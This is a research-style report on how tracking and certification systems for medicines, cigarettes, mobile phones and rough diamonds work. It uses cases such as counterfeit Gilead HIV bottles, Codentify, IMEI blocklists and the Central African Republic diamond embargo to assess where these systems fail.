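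Congress passed the American law in November 2013 and gave the industry ten years to introduce electronic tracing of individual packages. A few months before the deadline, the FDA announced that it would not enforce the main requirements until November 2024. In October 2024 it granted more time to firms that had begun to connect their systems. Manufacturers had until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025.

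The firms struggled with missing or wrong data. If a wholesaler received a crate of medicine that didn't match its electronic record, it would have to hold the crate until someone fixed the record. FDA worried about delaying drugs that were already in short supply. European regulators had faced the same choice and also put supply first, letting pharmacists dispense packs despite alerts.

Small pharmacies have received the longest extension. FDA first exempted them until November 2026 and later extended this to 27 November 2027, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. The exemption applies if the company that owns the pharmacy has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. FDA wants time to finish an assessment of these businesses, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting. Full tracing will therefore start at least 14 years after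 Congress passed the law, and until then some packs can reach pharmacies without a complete electronic record.

### Who pays

In Europe, the companies licensed to sell the medicines pay for the verification system, while pharmacies and hospitals pay for the staff time. The Commission's report gives no total for either. If cancelling a code takes five seconds, cancelling 9 billion a year takes about 12.5 million hours, or the working time of about 7,000 people. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on how well scanning fits into dispensing.

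Each American firm has to set up its own systems and connect them to those of its suppliers and customers. FDA's exemptions include no figure for the industry's costs. The assessment of small pharmacies may provide some evidence, since these pharmacies have the fewest staff to share the work.

The cost of stopping one falsified pack would be hard to work out even with a good estimate of the total cost. Dividing the European cost by 11 cases would give a very large sum per case, but it would ignore any forgers the system deterred.

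### Refilled bottles of HIV medicine

While American firms were still preparing for electronic tracing, a large fraud showed how little protection the older records gave. The drug company Gilead sued a network of distributors and pharmacies in 2021 over bottles of its HIV medicines. Gilead's *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) alleged that counterfeiters had emptied authentic bottles, put in other tablets and resealed them. Each bottle came with a false "pedigree", a document supposedly listing every sale back to Gilead.

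Complaints from patients and pharmacies alerted Gilead to suspect bottles. *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara* (2021), by the company's quality director, describes investigations of eight of them, all of which Gilead judged counterfeit. Several contained Seroquel, an antipsychotic, instead of the HIV medicine Biktarvy. One patient took a tablet and afterwards could not speak or walk. Laboratory tests showed that several bottles had a second seal glued over the remains of the original. At least three were also missing a two-dimensional code that genuine bottles have on the base.

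Gilead could spot errors in the pedigrees by checking its own records. One pedigree dated Gilead's sale of a bottle to August 2019, four months before Gilead made that lot. Another dated a sale to January 2021, though Gilead had finished selling that lot in August 2020. A third named an authorised distributor as the source, but the distributor told Gilead it had never supplied the next firm listed. No one made these comparisons before the bottles reached patients. One pharmacy says it reported a bottle to its wholesaler, Safe Chain, in October 2020, but Gilead has no record of hearing about it until February 2021.

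Gilead puts the total at 85,247 bottles over two years, according to pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network*. It received only a limited number of reports of wrong tablets, so many of the bottles may have held real HIV medicine with a false history. Prosecutors likewise described a diversion scheme when they charged Safe Chain's two owners. A jury convicted both, and they were sentenced to a total of 38 years in prison, according to the US Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeit drugs, lists the case as under appeal.

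Looking up serial numbers would probably not have exposed these bottles, because genuine bottles carry genuine numbers. The European system could have caught any that a pharmacy had already dispensed, if the pharmacy had cancelled their codes. It would have missed any stolen from a warehouse, unless someone had reported the theft so that the database could flag their codes.

The American system, once complete, should make it easier to find the false sale. An investigator could ask each firm for its electronic record and would discover that the authorised distributor had no record of selling to the next firm on the list. But a pharmacy would normally see only its own supplier's record, which could be accurate even if an earlier one was false, so someone would still have to be suspicious enough to ask for the earlier records.

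Gilead (2026) has since sued a group of licensed pharmacies, alleging that they sold counterfeit versions of its HIV medicines to other pharmacies through online marketplaces. Manufacturers, regulators and police cannot see the sales on these sites, and buyers typically don't learn the seller's name until the medicine arrives. Gilead has yet to prove its claims. If they are true, a licence does not guarantee that a firm keeps honest records. A registry that required both parties to confirm each sale would have stopped the false pedigree that named a real distributor, because that distributor would have had to confirm a sale it never made.

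## What happens when the tracked industry runs the tracking system?

Tobacco companies built a tracking system for their own cigarettes, but it was poorly suited to showing whether the companies supplied smugglers. Medicine manufacturers also upload their own codes, but they lose money when someone sells a fake, whereas a cigarette maker has already been paid for a genuine pack by the time a smuggler gets it. Governments have since taken over parts of the tracking, though there is little evidence so far that their systems reduce smuggling.

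### Why governments track cigarettes

Cigarettes are cheap to make but heavily taxed, so anyone who avoids the tax can undercut the shops and still profit. Ross, Husain and colleagues (2015), in *Approaches for Controlling Illicit Tobacco Trade*, put the illicit share of the world market at 11.6 per cent, or more than 650 billion cigarettes a year, and the lost revenue at $40.5 billion.

Some illicit cigarette packs are counterfeits. Others are "cheap whites", brands that a factory makes legally in one country for traders to sell illegally in another. The rest are genuine packs from the big companies, and tracking can help most with these. As with a recovered gun, the code on a seized pack should lead to its first buyer. If the authorities keep seizing packs sold to one wholesaler, they can also ask the manufacturer why it sold that wholesaler so many.

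In the 1990s, tobacco companies exported whole shipping containers of untaxed cigarettes to countries that had no market for them, and the cigarettes then disappeared into the contraband trade (Joossens and Roman, 2025, *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations*). *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) cites an estimate that about a third of all exported cigarettes ended up on the illicit market.

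Tobacco companies' own documents revealed their part in tobacco smuggling. Smuggling let them sell more cheaply and enter closed markets, and gave them an argument against tobacco taxes. *Global health 2050* describes how international companies organised smuggling from the United States into Canada in the mid-1990s, which led Canada to cut its tobacco tax temporarily. Canada's four major tobacco companies later pleaded guilty to smuggling and paid fines totalling C$1.7 billion.

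### The settlements with the EU

The EU sued several manufacturers in New York in 2000, accusing them of a global smuggling scheme. Philip Morris International (PMI) settled in July 2004, agreeing to pay $1.25 billion over 12 years. In 2007, Japan Tobacco International agreed to pay $400 million. In 2010, British American Tobacco (BAT) agreed to pay $200 million and Imperial Tobacco $300 million. These sums total $2.15 billion, although Gilmore and colleagues elsewhere give $1.9 billion.

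The companies also had to put trackable codes on their products and pay extra whenever officials made a large seizure of their genuine cigarettes. From 2006 to 2012, these extra payments covered only 0.08 per cent of the excise that governments were losing, while the companies' products made up at least 74 per cent of illicit tobacco. Other penalties could also be light. BAT's 2014 fine for oversupplying Belgium later fell from £650,000 to £10,000.

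The agreements with BAT and Imperial run until 2030. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, manages them and has never issued a notice of non-compliance. That could mean the companies have complied or that nobody has checked closely enough. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) concludes that the usefulness of the agreements "has not been clearly demonstrated".

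### How Codentify worked

PMI applied for a patent on its own code system, Codentify, three months after its settlement. In 2010 it licensed the system for free to its three main competitors, and the four companies began jointly promoting it to governments.

Codentify printed two codes on each pack as it came off the production line. The first recorded details such as the line and the time of production. The system computed the second, a 12-character code, from the first with a digital signature, which depends on a secret key. Someone checking the pack could test whether the two codes belonged together, so a forger could not make up a valid pair. But a forger could copy both codes from a genuine pack, because Codentify had no physical security feature. Tax stamps, the main rival technology, combine a code with features such as holograms or fluorescent fibres.

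The critics' main worry was unreported production rather than copied codes. Suppose a factory makes a million packs but codes and reports only 900,000. The records look perfect because every reported code is valid and the other 100,000 packs are in no database. Only someone with an independent count of production would notice the gap. Gilmore and colleagues cite press reports of charges in Argentina that PMI had used Codentify in roughly this way, to hide production and avoid tax, but they don't report an outcome. A chip registry that relied on chipmakers' own records would miss unreported chips in the same way.

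The companies' joint agreement said that an "independent reputable organization" appointed by each government would operate and control the system. But the companies had already picked two candidates, Siemens and a Danish firm called FractureCode. When Kenya invited bids for a tracking system in 2012, BAT did not bid, but leaked emails show that it bought the tender documents for FractureCode and hired a consultant to represent the firm. A BAT manager wrote that without a third party the company would be much less able to "shape events".

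In June 2016 the companies' association announced that it had sold Codentify to a new firm, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. Inexto's managing director had spent 14 years at PMI, and he and two other senior staff had co-invented Codentify.

### The industry's reply

The tobacco companies present themselves as victims of the illicit trade, emphasising counterfeits and cheap whites. Their association's brochure promised governments "full" control of Codentify. After the sale to Inexto, a PMI spokesperson said the system now complied with the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Inexto's director has since suggested that his firm rebuilt it from scratch.

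Trade associations in Germany and Austria raised a more basic objection in 2017, when the EU was drafting its own rules. They argued that tracking covers only the legal supply chain, so it provides no information about cigarettes that were never in it.

This objection is more convincing now than when most illicit cigarettes came from the big companies. The auditors report that police and customs have found illegal factories in almost all member states, and that seizures contain fewer genuine products relative to counterfeits than before. An illegal factory can recover its set-up costs within a few weeks. It does not apply for codes, and EU tracking doesn't cover the raw tobacco or machines it needs. In July 2025 the Commission proposed closer monitoring of raw tobacco, but the proposal had still not been adopted in May 2026.

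The seizure figures fit two explanations for the decline in genuine packs. The settlements and codes might have worked, or criminals might have found it cheaper to make cigarettes near their customers than to smuggle them.

### What the WHO Protocol forbids

The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a treaty adopted in 2012 under the WHO's tobacco convention, has been in force since September 2018. Each member country must ensure that every pack made in or imported into its territory carries a unique, secure marking with information about its manufacture and distribution. The national systems are supposed to feed a global one, so that an investigator in one country can ask about a pack from another.

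The Protocol also requires that a country's tracking duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". The government must control the system, and *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* says that Codentify does not meet this requirement.

It is less clear what counts as the industry. A government that wants to check a supplier may have to search patent registers and ask where its managers used to work and who its other customers are. Gilmore and colleagues suggest a simpler rule of rejecting anything based on Codentify or on technology that a tobacco company has ever owned. This would avoid much of the investigation, but it would also exclude a firm that had become truly independent.

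Countries have had an interim system for exchanging information globally since September 2023, but Joossens and Roman described it as still not operational in October 2025. At that time, 57 per cent of member countries reported having a national tracking system.

### Who runs the European system

The EU began tracking cigarettes and rolling tobacco in 2019 and extended the system to all tobacco products in May 2024. According to EUbusiness, each member state appoints an "ID issuer" to generate the codes and must ensure its independence. This addresses part of the problem with Codentify because manufacturers can no longer create their own codes, though they could still leave packs uncoded.

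Under the Tobacco Products Directive, manufacturers sign contracts with outside companies to store the tracking data. The Commission must approve each company and contract. Manufacturers also provide the equipment that distributors use to record packs, and they propose and pay the auditor who monitors the storage company. This arrangement is meant to make the industry bear the cost without giving it control, but the storage companies and auditors still have tobacco companies as clients.

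According to Borkowski and Fibbi's *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look* (2024), the system records each pack's movements up to its delivery to a particular shop, but not its sale to a smoker. Joossens and Roman, of the anti-smoking group Smoke Free Partnership, estimated that the EU would have required 180 to 200 billion codes by the end of 2025.

Critics say the separation from the industry is incomplete. ITSA, a trade association for tax-stamp suppliers, argues that the system violates the Protocol and relies too much on companies in the supply chain to report accurately. Its members would gain from a switch to stamps with built-in tracking, but its point about reporting is sound. The Canary, a campaigning news site, reports that members of the European Parliament objected when a former Commission official took an executive job at Dentsu Tracking, which had won a contract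 for the system. Dentsu denies that he improperly influenced the award.

The auditors found that manufacturers also have voluntary cooperation agreements with about half of the member states. These agreements are generally secret, and even the customs authorities in the four countries the auditors visited did not know what was in them. Officials there value the companies' help in telling genuine cigarettes from fakes, but the auditors worry that the agreements could steer enforcement towards the problems manufacturers care about most.

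### Results in Kenya and the EU

Despite BAT's efforts, Kenya gave its contract to SICPA, a supplier of secure tax stamps with no ties to the tobacco industry. The system was fully in place by March 2014. According to government figures, legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49 per cent between 2013 and 2015, and tobacco tax revenue rose by 20 per cent.

The rise in legal sales could mean that smokers switched from smuggled packs to taxed ones, or that factories began declaring packs they used to hide. But the figures come from the government that bought the system, and they do not include the illicit share before or after. If sales rose by 49 per cent and revenue by only 20 per cent, the tax collected on each unit sold fell by about a fifth. Smokers may have moved to cheaper brands, or the tax rules may have changed, and either would mean that something besides the tracking system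 was affecting the market.

In the EU, the available estimates show illicit cigarette consumption rising. The accounting firm KPMG, working for PMI, estimates that illicit cigarettes made up 9.2 per cent of consumption in 2024 (Brussels Signal's *Strict anti tobacco legislation has backfired KPMG study indicates* (2025)) and 10.3 per cent in 2025 (EU Reporter (2026)). The number of illicit cigarettes rose from 38.9 billion to 41.8 billion. Total consumption fell by about 4 per cent over the same year, so the illicit share would have risen to about 9.6 per cent even if the number of illicit cigarettes had stayed the same.

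These figures do not prove that tracking failed, because they include counterfeits, which the system was never likely to stop. KPMG classed 15.3 billion of the 2024 cigarettes as counterfeits, 20 per cent more than the year before. A fairer test would be whether fewer genuine packs leave the legal supply chain now than before 2019, after allowing for other market changes.

Nobody has published such a test. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) credits the shared tracking rules with helping trade between member states. Its executive summary lists the tracking system among the resource-intensive parts of the law but gives no estimate of its effect on smuggling. The cost per pack is hard to work out because 15 member states could not fully estimate the staff time they spend on tobacco rules, and the Commission lacked data on companies' costs.

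### Who produces the estimates

Only four member states told the auditors that they had official data on the size of their illicit market, and others relied on industry-funded studies such as KPMG's. The auditors advise caution with the KPMG report and found no reliable independent estimate for the EU as a whole, so it is impossible to tell whether KPMG's total is too high or too low, or by how much. A government that has just paid for a tracking system would prefer a low figure. PMI has a reason to prefer a high one, since tobacco companies often argue that taxes and strict rules drive smokers to the black market.

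The sources can at least be compared on where illicit cigarettes come from.

| Percentage of illicit cigarettes | Big companies' products | Cheap whites | Counterfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2012 (customs seizures) | 69 | 25 | 7 |
| EU, 2016 (KPMG, with industry funding) | 58 | 34 | 8 |
| UK, 2016 (seizures, for the Department of Health) | 69 | 14 | 18 |

The industry-funded study gives the big companies the smallest share. Part of the gap may be real, since the rows cover different places, and KPMG used modelling and industry data instead of seizures. Part of it comes from how researchers classify brands. KPMG's earlier reports counted Classic, an Imperial brand, as a cheap white for several years when it was among the most seized brands in Europe. The British study also counted West and Winston as cheap whites, though they too belong to big companies. The table shows that study's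 results after Gilmore and colleagues reclassified the two brands. Gilmore and colleagues belong to a tobacco control research group and are firm critics of the industry, but they explain the change, so readers can judge it.

None of the rows shows how many of these packs the companies knowingly supplied. A genuine pack can reach the illicit market because a manufacturer oversupplied a wholesaler or because a trader bought it legally in a low-tax country. Tracking data could help tell these cases apart.

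The data might also help detect sales of cigarettes that were never in the system. Borkowski and Fibbi, who work for the Commission, propose predicting how many cigarettes each shop should receive and looking for clusters of shops that receive far fewer, since an illegal seller may have moved in nearby. They couldn't use real data because of confidentiality, so they simulated 196 shops over 120 delivery periods, with 22 illegal sellers.

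The method raised 194 alerts, and 94 per cent of them were for shops with an illegal seller nearby. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that about 38 per cent of shops picked at random would have had one nearby. They also imply that the method missed about 98 per cent of the cases it could have correctly flagged. The authors chose a strict threshold because investigators have limited time and prefer a few good leads.

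Sales at real shops would be harder to predict, since a new supermarket or a closed road can also reduce sales across a neighbourhood. It is also unclear who would act on the alerts. Joossens and Roman say they do not know whether the EU uses its tracking data at all, or whether the police in every country can see it.

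## Can a stolen phone be found or made useless by its identity number?

A phone's identity number can show which country a stolen phone has reached, but the police rarely recover it. Mobile networks can also use the number to block the phone, though many networks abroad don't. Tracking phones ought to be easier than tracking cigarettes or medicines, because a phone sends its number to the network whenever it connects, so nobody has to scan it.

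### Fifteen digits and a blocklist

The International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI) is a 15-digit number that identifies the modem inside a phone. The first eight digits give the brand and model. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, assigns these eight digits to manufacturers, as the Colombian telecoms regulator CRC explains. The next six are a serial number that the manufacturer gives the individual phone. The last is a check digit, which helps detect typing errors.

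Suppose the first 14 digits are 35012345 004417. The check digit calculation starts by doubling every second digit (5, 1, 3, 5, 0, 4 and 7), which gives 10, 2, 6, 10, 0, 8 and 14. Their digits add up to 23, counting 10 as 1 + 0 and 14 as 1 + 4. The other seven digits (3, 0, 2, 4, 0, 4 and 1) add up to 14, so the total is 37. The check digit must bring the total up to a multiple of ten, so it is 3, and the full IMEI is 350123450044173. If a shop assistant mistypes one digit, the total will not be a multiple of ten. But anyone can calculate a check digit, so a correct one does not show that a number is genuine.

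A thief who replaces the SIM card changes the customer's identity on the network but not the phone's identity number, the IMEI. When the phone connects, the network looks up the IMEI in a register and refuses service if the number is on a blocklist, as it should be once the owner has reported the phone stolen. Operators share their blocklists through the GSMA.

### Where blocking fails

Darren Scates, the technology chief of London's Metropolitan Police, told a House of Commons hearing on phone theft that the GSMA's system covers only about 10 per cent of the world's network operators (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Coverage is poor in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. British networks block stolen phones fairly well, which Scates thinks is probably why most of them now go abroad. Even in Britain, a block may miss some IMEIs on a phone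 that has several.

To find out where stolen phones go, the Met gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 of them and asked which countries they had reconnected in. It concluded that about 75 per cent had gone abroad, including about 28 per cent to Algeria and the same share to China or Hong Kong. This method cannot locate a phone that never reconnected, such as one that was taken apart.

The police may know where a stolen phone is and still not recover it, and proposals to verify the location of AI chips would face the same difficulty. One member of the committee had tracked his own stolen phone to a specific place in south London and, within two days, to another in Algeria. LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'* reports that thieves took 587,498 phones in London between 2017 and February 2024, and that the police recovered 13,998, or 2.4 per cent. Location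 data is more useful in bulk, because when many stolen phones turn up at one address, the police can investigate whoever is collecting them.

Blocking also fails if someone alters the phone's IMEI. An operator may catch an invented number because its first eight digits match no real model. A number copied from a working phone is harder to catch. European pharmacies can detect copied codes on medicines because each code is valid for only one sale. An IMEI has to work every day, so the operator has to notice that two phones are using the same one.

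In September 2025 Chile's telecommunications regulator, Subtel, ordered operators to pay for a central system that looks for copied phone identity numbers (IMEIs). The order, *Fija norma técnica que regula el sistema que permite el bloqueo efectivo* (2025), avoids disrupting phones already in use. A circular from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, proposes a worldwide registry of genuine IMEIs. Countries or manufacturers would report which numbers they had produced, so other countries could recognise invented ones.

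### Colombia's list of permitted phones

Since 2011 Colombia has kept a national list of permitted IMEIs as well as a blocklist, and operators are supposed to refuse any phone that is not on the permitted list. A phone with an invented number should therefore be refused even if nobody has reported it stolen. *Ensayo y error* (Castañeda, 2020), written for the Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, assessed the scheme using figures from the mobile industry.

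| Year | IMEIs blocked as stolen | IMEIs blocked as unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.22 million | 0.45 million |
| 2014 | 1.41 million | 2.19 million |
| 2015 | 1.11 million | 2.31 million |
| 2016 | 1.33 million | 3.37 million |
| 2017 | 1.48 million | 2.39 million |
| 2018 | 1.24 million | 1.65 million |

The number of phones blocked as stolen shows no clear trend. An industry estimate of 2.1 million thefts in 2009 comes from a different source than the blocklist figures, so the lower numbers after the scheme began may not reflect a real fall in theft. Police records go back to 2003 but are also a poor baseline, because even in 2017 they included only about 9 per cent of the thefts in the blocklist.

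From 2014 to 2018 operators blocked 11.9 million IMEIs as unregistered, nearly twice as many as they blocked as stolen. These blocks peaked in 2016, when a new rule required operators to allow only registered, approved and unaltered phones from 1 August, according to Ámbito Jurídico's *Los operadores empezarán a requerir el registro IMEI de todos los celulares* (2016). Some of the unregistered phones may have been smuggled, but Castañeda thinks most belonged to people who had not done the paperwork.

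IMEI copying also continued. In 2017 and 2018 operators blocked 1.4 million IMEIs as duplicates and 2.7 million as invalid. Some of these may belong to stolen phones whose original numbers were already on the blocklist.

The permitted list cannot be used to count the phones in use, because discarded phones stay on it. Operators and importers had added about 180 million IMEIs by the end of 2017, while Castañeda's theft rates imply that the country had only about 62 million phones. Castañeda also reports that repeated rule changes raised costs for operators, manufacturers, users and the authorities, but gives no total.

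The scheme is still in force and places some of the burden on lawful owners, according to a letter from the regulator, CRC (2026). Importers register the phones they bring in, but people who buy a phone abroad must register it themselves. If the network blocks an unregistered phone, the owner can still register it, and the operator then has up to 60 hours to unblock it. When two phones share an IMEI, the number stays on the blocklist permanently. The owner of the genuine phone can keep using it only by proving that nobody has altered it.

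Operators also blocked 3.2 million IMEIs in 2017 and 2018 because the regulator, CRC, had not approved the phone models, a reason with no obvious connection to theft. CRC abolished this ground for blocking in 2025. It later had to correct the operator Claro after complaints that Claro was still refusing to register unapproved phones.

### Locks tied to the owner's account

Apple introduced a different kind of protection in September 2013, Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's Apple account. A wiped phone won't work again until it contacts Apple's servers and someone enters the owner's account details. According to Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025), the lock comes on automatically when a user enables Find My, the app for locating a lost phone. More than 90 per cent of British users have done so. Google has a similar lock for Android phones.

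An activation lock doesn't depend on local networks, so it should work as well in Algiers as in London. It is also in place before the theft, while a blocklist works only after the owner reports the phone.

Some companies lock phones to enforce payment. Trustonic, whose chief executive Dion Price gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, records the IMEIs of new phones before customers first switch them on. If a courier loses a phone or a customer stops paying for it, the seller can have it locked within 30 seconds of its next connection. Price said that one Mexican client had been losing 35 per cent of the phones it financed to unpaid debts, fraud and theft, and that the system cut this to under 1 per cent in 18 months. He was promoting his own product, and the figure doesn't separate theft from debt. He also said that thieves usually move to a competitor's phones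 after six to nine months, so the locks have to cover the whole market.

### Theft after the 2013 lock

Early results of Apple's lock looked good. In the months after its launch, iPhone robberies fell by 38 per cent in San Francisco and iPhone thefts by 24 per cent in London, according to MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014). In New York, iPhone robberies fell by 19 per cent in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year earlier. MacRumors (2015) reported larger falls for the lock's first 12 months.

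Officials campaigning for such locks publicised these figures. The Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013) announced that the mayor had joined New York's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney in pressing phone makers for the locks. Theft might also have fallen without the lock. One way to check is to compare iPhones with all smartphones, using figures from The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellphone 'kill switch' leads to sharp declines in theft*.

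| City | Fall in iPhone theft | Fall in all smartphone theft |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 40% | 27% |
| New York | 25% | 16% |
| London | 50% | apparently the same |

The second column includes iPhones, so it overstates the fall in thefts of other phones in the two American cities. If half of all stolen smartphones were iPhones, thefts of other phones fell by 14 per cent in San Francisco and 7 per cent in New York. A general decline in phone theft would then explain only about a third of the fall in iPhone theft. The lock probably accounts for some of the rest. But thieves may also have switched to other phones, in which case the lock moved some thefts instead of preventing them.

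The London figures do not support the same conclusion. If thefts of other phones fell as steeply as thefts of iPhones, something besides Apple's lock probably contributed to the drop. Comparing phone thefts with thefts of wallets and bags would help show whether street theft as a whole was falling.

### Why theft rose again

Londoners reported about 64,000 phones stolen in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024. Scates said that theft rates were similar in Madrid, Paris and Barcelona. About 80 per cent of the phones reported stolen in London were Apple devices, though owners may be more likely to report the theft of an expensive phone. Most of these Apple devices would have had Activation Lock, yet gangs were still paying £300 to £400 for a stolen phone that costs £1,000 or more new.

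Buyers abroad could often get the phones working. Most stolen phones were being reactivated, which Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, blames on security flaws. Criminals also try to trick or threaten owners into giving up their account details. Once a phone is unlocked, blocking its IMEI does little to prevent its use if the local mobile network doesn't apply the blocklist. *Phone giants under pressure to 'design out' thefts* (Tahir, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the Met alleged that a single criminal network had sent up to 40,000 stolen phones from the UK to China in a year. *Mobile Phone Theft Reduction* (2026), from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that three men have since pleaded guilty to handling stolen goods in the case.

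Thieves can still sell the parts of a phone that nobody can unlock. Apple says the parts can be worth more than the whole phone, while Price estimated that only 7 to 9 per cent of stolen phones worldwide end up as parts. Both could be right if reselling a working phone is usually easier than dismantling it. In that case, a better lock would push more phones into the parts trade.

Apple extended Activation Lock to parts in October 2024. If a repairer fits a supported part from a locked iPhone, the customer sees a warning. The part still works, but some features perform worse, so the change lowers the value of stolen parts without eliminating it.

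Since October 2023 the Met has also asked Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone whose IMEI is on the stolen list. This would extend the British blocklist to countries whose networks do not apply it. Apple feared that people would falsely report other people's phones, and said that more than 1,000 impostors a month already try to obtain users' data or delete their accounts. Vodafone had told the Met that it saw no significant abuse of network blocking, and an operator can reverse a mistaken block. Google's engineer replied that Google's lock uses accounts instead of IMEIs and that the industry would have to agree on any change.

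Some MPs suspected a commercial motive, since victims buy new phones and the stolen ones still generate income from services. Apple denied profiting from theft and wrote to the committee later that month that it was considering IMEI blocking. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, told the hearing that blocking would help but not change the situation greatly, because the companies already have account locks. She also warned that gangs might respond to lower prices by stealing more phones.

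### London's figures for 2026

Apple strengthened its security worldwide in early 2026 and began sharing data on stolen phones with the Met. In June, Rowley said that the share of stolen phones being reactivated had dropped from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent or less, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*. Timing could explain part of the drop, because a recently stolen phone has had less time to reach a buyer and reconnect. A fairer comparison would follow phones stolen before and after the update for the same number of months.

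Theft has also fallen. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025. There were 39,793 in the first eight months of 2026, 19 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The "four-year low" refers only to the month of August. The 3,963 offences in August 2026 were the fewest in any August since 2022, when there were 3,311.

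It is hard to say how much of this is due to Apple. Theft fell by 12 per cent in 2025, before the update, and the Met was meanwhile arresting more thieves and raiding the shops that handle stolen phones. The decline was also concentrated in Westminster, which accounted for about 4,500 of the 6,700 drop in offences in the first five months of 2026. Theft fell by 45.8 per cent there, while the same figures imply a fall of only about 10 per cent in the rest of London. A stronger lock on every iPhone should discourage theft across the city, so policing or some other local change probably explains much of the drop in Westminster.

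Criminals are already adapting. The Met reports that they increasingly pose as trusted organisations to get victims' passwords, and Rowley expects them to break up more phones for parts, though at a lower profit.

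## Can certificates and audits show where a diamond or a metal came from?

Certificates and audits mostly show what firms and officials have declared about where a diamond or a metal came from, and smugglers have often evaded them. Unlike a phone, which sends its own number to the network, a rough diamond or a lump of tin ore has no identifying number. Traders mix stones from different mines in one parcel, and smelters melt ore from several countries together. Governments and companies therefore track parcels, sacks and paperwork instead of the goods themselves.

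### How a parcel of diamonds gets its certificate

In the 1990s, rebels in Sierra Leone, Angola and Liberia paid for their wars partly by selling diamonds. South Africa called a meeting in the town of Kimberley in 2000 to discuss the problem, and a certification scheme, the Kimberley Process, began in 2003. It has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as one participant, according to The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026).

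A digger in Sierra Leone typically sells a stone to a local dealer, who sells it to an exporter. The exporter takes a parcel of stones to a government office, which issues a certificate for it. The parcel travels in a sealed, tamper-resistant container, and customs officers in the importing country check that the certificate is valid. *The Kimberley Process*, a guide from Antwerp's diamond trade body, AWDC, explains that participants may trade legally only with each other. An uncertified parcel should therefore find no legal buyer abroad.

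The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) also requires governments to punish violations and exchange figures on production, imports and exports. If one country reports sending 10,000 carats to another, which reports receiving 15,000, the difference needs explaining. Participants inspect each other's controls during review visits.

A Kimberley Process certificate covers a diamond's journey only from one customs office to the next. Before that, knowing where the diamond came from depends on how well the exporting government supervises its diggers and dealers. Companies don't have to undergo independent audits, so other governments cannot check what a certificate is based on, according to *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today’s mineral governance* (2025) by IPIS, a Belgian research institute that belongs to the scheme's coalition of campaign groups. After import, a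 dealer can combine several parcels and export the stones again with a certificate of "mixed origin", which need not name any country. The controls do not apply to cut stones.

Diamonds from different sources have many chances to be mixed. India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). The world mined under 99 million carats that year, according to ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026), so some of the stones must have come from older stocks or entered India more than once.

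Forgers also copy the certificates, and the Kimberley Process has warned traders about fake ones from the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United Arab Emirates has issued its first digital certificate, with a code that lets the recipient check who issued it and when, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026). Paper certificates remain compulsory, and an international pilot will follow in 2027. Digital certificates should make forgery harder, but an official can still issue a genuine one for smuggled stones.

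### The embargo on the Central African Republic

The Central African Republic is the best-documented test of whether the Kimberley Process can stop conflict diamonds. In 2013 the Seleka rebel coalition overthrew the government, and the Kimberley Process banned the country's diamond exports. From 2016 it allowed exports from government-controlled zones where rebels stayed away, people could move safely and officials could trace the stones. By 2019 eight districts had qualified, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*.

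A US-funded study published by LandLinks compared legal exports with estimates of production by the US Geological Survey.

| Diamonds from the Central African Republic | Carats |
|---|---|
| Legal exports in 2012, before the embargo | 365,917 |
| Estimated production in 2017 | 330,000 |
| Part of that production from zones allowed to export | 164,000 |
| Legal exports in 2018 | 11,526 |

If production in 2018 was the same as in 2017, about 97 per cent of the diamonds were not exported legally. LandLinks assumes that all of these were smuggled abroad, though some may have stayed in stock. Even in the zones that were allowed to export, legal exports were only about 7 per cent of production, so the ban cannot fully explain the gap. LandLinks also blames buyers who under-declared their purchases, smuggling networks at the airport in the capital, Bangui, and the fact that no smuggler had been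 punished in recent years. The export rules also hurt legal trade, because monthly checks on parcels delayed sales and some large buying houses left.

Smuggling was common before the war too. Verbruggen (2022) cites expert estimates, including the World Bank's, that smugglers took 25 to 40 per cent of the country's diamonds before 2013, though he uses a figure of about 20 per cent himself. On any of these figures, the smuggled share rose steeply under the embargo.

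UN experts estimated that 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, had been smuggled out since the embargo began, according to Max (2015), *UN Panel Says Illegal Diamond Trafficking Still Financing CAR Conflict*. That is roughly 60,000 carats a year, about a fifth of what LandLinks's figures imply for 2018. Fighting may have stopped much of the mining in the embargo's early years, or the experts may have missed many of the stones.

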